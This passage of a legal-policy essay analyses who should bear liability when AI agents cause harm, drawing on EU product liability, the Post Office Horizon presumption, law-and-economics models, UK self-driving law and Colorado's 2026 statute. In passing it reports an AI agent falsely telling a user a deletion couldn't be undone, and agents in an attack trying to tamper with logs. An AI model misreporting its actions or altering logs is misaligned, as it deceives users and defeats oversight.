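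Even a commercial developer would gain something from having lost control of its model. It could argue that the defect arose after release, when somebody removed the safeguards, and that person might then become the manufacturer. The claimant could reply that the model was already defective at release because anyone could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. This reply is strong if the model gives dangerous capabilities to strangers, but weak if it sorts invoices. If a hobbyist's non-commercial model injures somebody directly, with no business involved, the victim has nobody to sue under the directive.

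The most general objection is that strict liability will slow innovation. The best version of this objection is that a developer captures only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold a model that would have done more good than bad. One reply is that the developer can raise its price, and that users of a dangerous model should pay more than users of a safe one. That works for paid services but badly for models that developers give away. A Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, replied, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a fair point about products that injure people in ordinary use, but it doesn't address the concern that useful models won't be released.

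Neither side has much experience with software to cite yet. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can buy insurance against liability under it. By then, Finland's software makers will have spent four years without the development-risk defence while Sweden's had it, so the Commission should have at least one comparison to make.

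## Choosing who is presumed liable

The European presumptions of defect help an injured person against a company that holds the evidence. English criminal law has a presumption that instead helped the organisation holding the evidence, and it helped to convict innocent people. From 1999, Post Office branches in the UK kept their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon computer system. Software faults made money appear to be missing. The Post Office accused the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them.

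The courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, a rule that a minister summed up in the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as "the computer is always right". Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of court unless the party relying on them showed that the machine had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the presumption later replaced it.

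In theory, a sub-postmaster only had to show that Horizon might have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then had to prove that it worked. But she could see only the figures on her screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of known bugs. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

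The Ministry of Justice attributed the convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and doubted that changing the presumption would add protection, according to BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain. This is partly right, since honest disclosure would have given the defendants what they needed. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had to investigate the faults before each trial, and hiding them would have been harder.

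Reform has been slow. Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment to abolish the presumption in March 2026, when the government seemed ready to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all require more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament). On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *Minutes* (2026) also mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that the computer worked. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, left the matter out, so the presumption survived. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) was consulting on a draft rule that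 would require proof that machine-generated evidence is reliable.

The English committee's worry is reasonable, because courts shouldn't need an expert witness to vouch for every till receipt. The government has suggested distinguishing evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an AI system's output, from evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message. The restaurant's case would contain both kinds. The hosting company's record that a deletion command arrived at 3.14 p.m. needs little proof, but the agent's explanation of why it sent the command needs a great deal, given that Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't roll back a deletion.

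### Who pays first, who proves what and who pays in the end

The Horizon presumption settled only who had the burden of proof. People who say the deployer of an AI system should be "liable by default" may mean that it should carry that burden, that it should pay the victim first, or that it should bear the final cost. A legislature can decide these separately. It could make the bookkeeping firm pay the restaurant $100,000 within a month, then presume the developer had been careless unless it produced its test results, and finally split the cost, with the developer paying $70,000 and the firm $30,000.

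The restaurant cares most about who pays first, because it needs the money before two companies finish arguing. Who bears the final cost matters more for safety, since a company that expects to get all its money back has little reason to be careful. The burden of proof determines who is liable when nobody can find out what happened, which is common with AI agents.

Someone who must disprove a presumption needs access to the evidence, as the Horizon scandal showed. If Parliament presumed the bookkeeping firm at fault for a defect inside a model that only the developer could examine, the firm would be in much the same position as a sub-postmaster.

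### What makes a party a good choice

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party now called the cheapest cost avoider. A court doesn't have to work out the ideal precaution itself if it puts the cost on the party best able to compare precautions with the harm they prevent, because that party then has a reason to find the right one. The developer of the bookkeeping agent can improve the model for every customer at once, at a small cost per customer. But the firm knows which of its folders hold a client's only copies, and it can turn on an approval step within an afternoon.

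Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, added in 1980 that harm depends on how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, a careful company pays nothing for accidents that reasonable care doesn't prevent, so it may use a dangerous machine too much. Strict liability makes the company count those accidents as a cost of each use. This argument favours putting liability on whoever controls how much the system is used. That is mainly the deployer, which decides how many jobs to give an agent, though the developer has some influence through its prices and advertising.

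Ability to pay matters too. A small bookkeeping firm may not have $100,000, and a hobbyist who released a model may have even less. Insurance solves this only if insurers can estimate the risk. They can for ordinary carelessness, because clerks at different firms make their mistakes on different days. But a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of firms in the same week.

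Finally, fairness is a good reason for the firm to answer to the restaurant. The firm chose to expose the restaurant to the agent, saved money by doing so, and would have had to pay for a careless clerk's mistakes. Fairness is a weaker reason for the firm to bear the whole cost in the end if the developer had advertised the agent as safe to leave unattended.

### Logs as evidence

Whoever holds the records of what an agent did can most easily explain an accident. The deployer usually has the instructions, the permissions and any approvals. The developer has the test results and knows which version of the model was running. If one company runs the model and another runs the software around it, each may have only some of the records.

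Ordinary negligence rules give a company a slightly perverse incentive not to keep detailed logs, because logs could prove the restaurant's case and the company might win without them. Courts can correct this by assuming that missing records would have helped the other side, as English judges sometimes do. That works best if companies know in advance which records they must keep. Colorado's new law, discussed below, requires developers and deployers to keep certain records for at least three years.

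DeBardeleben argues that unless liability is reflected in preventive controls and in the evidence kept for later review, it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". He also thinks the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. For the bookkeeping firm, that means keeping the logs where the agent can't tamper with them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with logs.

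Even logs kept honestly can mislead. The firm's log might show that the employee approved the deletion, when the button she clicked described it as "clean up". Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked the Lords how someone harmed by a computer glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). Courts should probably accept a log fairly readily as evidence against the company that kept it, but ask for more proof when the company uses it to blame somebody else. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, it emerged in August 2025 that officials had covered up a bug in the English court service's own software that had caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

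### What each rule would lead companies to do

To compare the possible rules, suppose that each time a firm deploys an agent, there is a 1% chance that the agent destroys records worth $100,000, so the average loss per deployment is $1,000. The deployer can add an approval step, which costs $200 in staff time and cuts the chance of harm by 60%. The developer can add a fix to the model, which costs $50 per deployment and halves the chance. If both do so, the chance falls to 0.2% (1% × 0.4 × 0.5).

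| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Average harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Deployer's approval step | $200 | $400 | $600 |
| Developer's fix | $50 | $500 | $550 |
| Both | $250 | $200 | $450 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider if only one company can act, but the total cost is lowest when both act. Looking for the single best party to hold liable can therefore miss the best result.

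Assume for now that the companies can't make deals with each other, everyone can pay, and courts can recognise carelessness. If nobody is liable, neither company gains from taking a precaution, and the restaurant bears the full $1,000.

If only the deployer is strictly liable, it adds the approval step, because $200 of staff time saves it $600 in damages, but the developer doesn't add the fix. If only the developer is strictly liable, it adds the fix, because spending $50 saves it $500 in damages, but the deployer lets the agent run without approval.

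The last rule makes the deployer pay the victim regardless of who was at fault, then lets it recover the money from the developer if the developer was careless. Leaving out the fix would be careless, because the fix costs much less than the harm it prevents. A developer that left it out would expect to repay at least $400 per deployment, so it spends the $50. The deployer then can't recover the remaining losses, so it has a reason to spend $200 on the approval step, which saves it $300.

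| Rule | Precautions taken | Victim bears | Deployer bears | Developer bears | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Deployer strictly liable | Approval step | $0 | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Developer strictly liable | Fix | $0 | $0 | $550 | $550 |
| Deployer pays first and recovers from a careless developer | Both | $0 | $400 | $50 | $450 |

Paying first and recovering later works well here partly because nobody has to know the costs in advance. If the approval step cost $350, it would not be worth adding once the developer had made its fix. The deployer would see this and leave the step out, and the total would be $550, the lowest possible. A deployer that was solely liable would still add the step because it could not rely on the developer to make the fix, and the total would be $750.

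The recovery claims don't have to succeed every time. With the approval step in place, the developer makes the fix as long as it expects to repay more than an eighth of the losses. Courts do more damage when they find careful developers careless. If they kept doing this, and deployers recovered more than a third of what they paid, the $200 step would save the deployer less than $200, and the deployer would stop taking it.

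### Bargaining, bankruptcy and careless victims

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain freely at no cost, they will reach the cheapest arrangement whoever is liable. Under deployer-only liability, the developer's fix would save the deployer another $200, so the deployer could offer $100 for it and both would be better off. Under developer-only liability, the developer could give a $250 discount to customers who keep the approval step on, because the step saves the developer $300. Every rule then leads to the same $450 total, and the rule affects only who ends up richer.

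Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares of liability by contract, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. That seems right for a bank buying a system from a large developer. But a bookkeeper who clicks "accept" on standard terms isn't negotiating, and she can't check whether the developer has made the fix she would be paying for. Strangers can't bargain at all, and Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber car, had no realistic way to pay the company to put a second employee in it.

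Now suppose the deployer has only $30,000. If it alone is liable, the approval step reduces its average payment by $180, from $300 to $120. The step costs $200, so the deployer skips it and the total returns to $1,000, of which the restaurant bears $700. The deployer's right to recover from the developer helps if the restaurant can also sue a careless developer directly for whatever the deployer can't pay. The developer then makes its fix and the total falls to $550. The restaurant still bears $350 on average, because the deployer can't pay the rest and a developer that made the fix wasn't careless, so doesn't owe it. Making only the developer liable would produce the same total and pay the restaurant in full.

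Compulsory insurance could make even a deployer with little money careful. With the developer's fix in place, and ignoring the insurer's own expenses, the premium would need to be about $500 without the approval step and $200 with it. The deployer would therefore save $300 on its premium by spending $200 on the step. But the insurer has to check that employees actually use it.

The victim may also have been able to prevent some of the loss. Suppose the restaurant could keep its own copies for $20, reducing the average harm by a fifth. If both companies have already taken their precautions, the copies save $40, and the total falls to $430. A restaurant that always received full compensation would have no financial reason to keep copies. If a court reduced its award by 20% for having none, the restaurant would lose $40, so it would spend the $20. Denying all compensation to a restaurant without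 copies would also persuade it to keep them, but deployers could then neglect customers they knew had no copies. Blame leakage is another danger, because the restaurant's award might shrink even though its conduct was no worse than before.

The example also shows Shavell's point about how much people use a machine. Even with both precautions, the average harm is $200 per job. Suppose a job is worth $350 to the firm. If courts require only reasonable care, the firm runs the agent because it pays just $250, which covers its own precaution and the developer's fix, included in the agent's price. The full cost is $450, so each job costs $100 more than it is worth. If the firm also had to pay for the remaining accidents, it would leave the job to a person.

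### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured. The injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer.

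Under the Act, a court can reduce the award of someone whose carelessness contributed to her own injury. A person in charge of the car receives nothing from the insurer if the accident happened entirely because she let the car drive itself when this was inappropriate. An insurer may also refuse to pay a policyholder who failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, but it still has to pay an injured pedestrian.

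The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal blame. It uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car who is able to take over. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge her over the way it drives. A government-authorised company, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, must answer to regulators for the car's driving. She loses the immunity if the car asks her to take over with enough notice and she doesn't. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

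This would protect many people from becoming moral crumple zones, but it would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez or George McGee. The immunity covers only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive safely without a human watching the road. Vasquez was supervising a test car, and McGee was using a driver-assistance system that required his attention. A manufacturer can therefore keep the driver responsible by selling its system as driver assistance. The 2024 Act tries to limit this by restricting the marketing of such systems as self-driving.

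The scheme has little track record. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to bring the whole of the 2024 Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The scheme would also be harder to apply to AI agents than to cars. Motorists must already buy insurance, number plates identify their cars, and insurers have long records of what crashes cost. But nobody has to insure a bookkeeping agent, and a company harmed by an anonymous agent may not know whom to ask for insurance details.

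### Colorado's division by relative fault

Colorado's new statute, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, divides the final cost and leaves the rest to existing law. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it replaced a broader 2024 law after growing concern about overregulation. The title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) indicates that the narrower law still didn't satisfy the Federal Trade Commission.

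Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over such a decision, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the deployer and how much to the developer. The rule covers only those discrimination claims, so it would not apply to the restaurant's lost records.

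An employer in Denver might use a screening tool that unlawfully rejects an older applicant, costing her $100,000. If a jury puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the tool's developer, the statute doesn't make either company liable for the whole sum, though it leaves in place any existing law that does. Without such a law, the applicant collects $70,000 from the employer and has to seek the rest from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, she loses $30,000. The statute creates no new way to assign part of the fault to her.

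The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This is sensible, because a company that sells scheduling software shouldn't have to pay when an employer secretly uses it to rank applicants by age. The statute covers marketing as well as documentation, so a developer can't avoid liability just by forbidding use in hiring decisions in its manual while its sales staff recommend it.

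The statute doesn't presume anyone at fault, so the applicant still has to prove discrimination by software she has never seen. But the employer must explain within 30 days what part the system played in an adverse decision. If she asks, it must also tell her who developed the system and which version it used, as far as the developer has supplied that information. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation first.

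Colorado also rejects the autonomy defence for these decisions. Under its law, using an automated system does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" a company's legal obligations. Like California's AB 316, the rule removes an excuse but does not specify which company should pay.

### How contracts and insurance can undo a default

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability, can reverse the effect of a default without changing the law. Suppose a legislature makes developers strictly liable, and the developer in the earlier example writes terms that require every deployer to reimburse it. The developer no longer gains from the $50 fix. The deployer now bears the losses and adds its approval step, so the total rises from $550 to $600.

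Indemnities affect who finally bears the cost much more than who pays first, so the victim is better protected than the deployer. The restaurant never signed the contract, so it can still collect from the developer, which must then recover the money from the deployer. If the deployer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worthless and the developer bears the cost.

Colorado's law voids any of these clauses that would make a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination. The law makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in a way the developer hadn't intended, but only if the developer gave its customers the documentation the law requires. This gives developers a good reason to document their systems honestly. Both companies can still buy insurance.

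A complete ban on indemnities would go too far, because they are one way companies reach the $450 result by bargaining. A hospital confident in its own supervision might accept the risk in return for a lower price, and nobody would be worse off. The case for a ban is much stronger where a large developer imposes the same terms on thousands of small customers.

Insurance may also fail to cover harm caused by AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. A firm whose general policy contains such a clause may not learn that it lacks cover until the restaurant sues. It then behaves and pays like the deployer with only $30,000.

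Insurers are understandably cautious because they have few past claims to price from and could face many at once. Some sell separate AI policies, and a policy that required approval steps and backups might do more for safety than general cover that didn't. But a law that makes deployers pay first does little for victims unless somebody checks that deployers can pay. British motor insurers can't use exclusions of this kind against an injured pedestrian, which is a large part of why that scheme might work.

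### Deployer, developer, both or whoever was careless

The argument for presuming the deployer liable is mostly about control and access. The restaurant knows the bookkeeping firm and has dealt with it, but may never learn which company trained the model. The firm decided to use an agent, chose what it could reach, and can immediately give it fewer risky jobs. The objection is that the firm can't repair a bad model, and that a developer who doesn't have to pay for the harm has no reason to repair it.

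In theory, a deployer that pays for harm caused by a developer's carelessness could have a right to recover the money from the developer. In practice, a firm with six employees would have to sue a company worth billions over test results it has never seen. The right would be useful only if the developer had to disclose those results, or if courts presumed it careless when it refused. Otherwise, a deployer that was only meant to pay first would usually never get the money back.

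Making the developer liable avoids that second lawsuit. The developer can protect every customer with one repair, and a large developer can insure against losses that would ruin a small firm. This default also works where a flaw does a little damage to each of many people, none of whom would sue a separate deployer over it. But it makes the developer pay for deployers' choices. A firm that gives an agent access to its clients' only backups would pay no more than a firm that keeps the backups out of reach, unless the developer could tell them apart and charge them different prices. The default also suits open-weight models poorly, because their developers may earn nothing from the people who run them.

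Whether the developer or the deployer is presumed liable makes no difference when one company is both. OpenAI had trained the models behind the Hugging Face attack and was running them itself, so it had built both the models and the safeguards around them.

Shared liability is attractive to a victim who can't tell which company was at fault. Under joint and several liability, she can collect her full damages from either one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception in American law that would apply this rule to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The exception would keep a victim from losing money because one careless party couldn't pay.

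Joint and several liability can be very harsh on a defendant that was barely at fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim has 1% of the fault, a rich defendant has 1% and a poor one has 98%, and the rich defendant may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Their exception would also cover users, so an individual who wrote a careless instruction could owe the whole amount.

Dividing the loss by a fixed formula would avoid this but might weaken the incentive to take care. If the companies in the worked example each paid half of every loss, the approval step would save the deployer only $150, so the deployer would not spend $200 on it. Both precautions would be worthwhile to the companies paying for them only if the deployer's share were between two-thirds and three-quarters. No legislature could know the right range for every kind of agent. Shares that depend on fault, as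 in Colorado, are more flexible, but somebody has to pay to investigate the fault.

Under a fault-based default, nobody pays unless the claimant proves carelessness. This is roughly what most victims have now. It spares a company that did everything it reasonably could, and it doesn't discourage useful systems by charging companies for unavoidable accidents. If courts were always accurate, it would also lead both companies in the example to take their precautions, for the same $450 total. The victim would then bear the remaining $200 of average harm, so this default is the cheapest for companies and the least generous to people like the restaurant's owner.

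Courts aren't always accurate, though, and this default is weakest when carelessness is hard to prove. Once the developer has made its fix, a deployer that skips the approval step causes an average of $500 in harm. If victims can prove carelessness in only a third of cases, the deployer expects to pay about $167, which is less than the $200 the step costs, so it saves money by skipping it.

Reversing the burden of proof would change that calculation without imposing strict liability. The deployer would have to show that it had limited the agent's permissions, required approval for irreversible actions and kept a backup out of the agent's reach. A careful firm with good logs could do this at fairly low cost. The deployer should not also have to prove what went wrong inside the model, because only the developer could do that.
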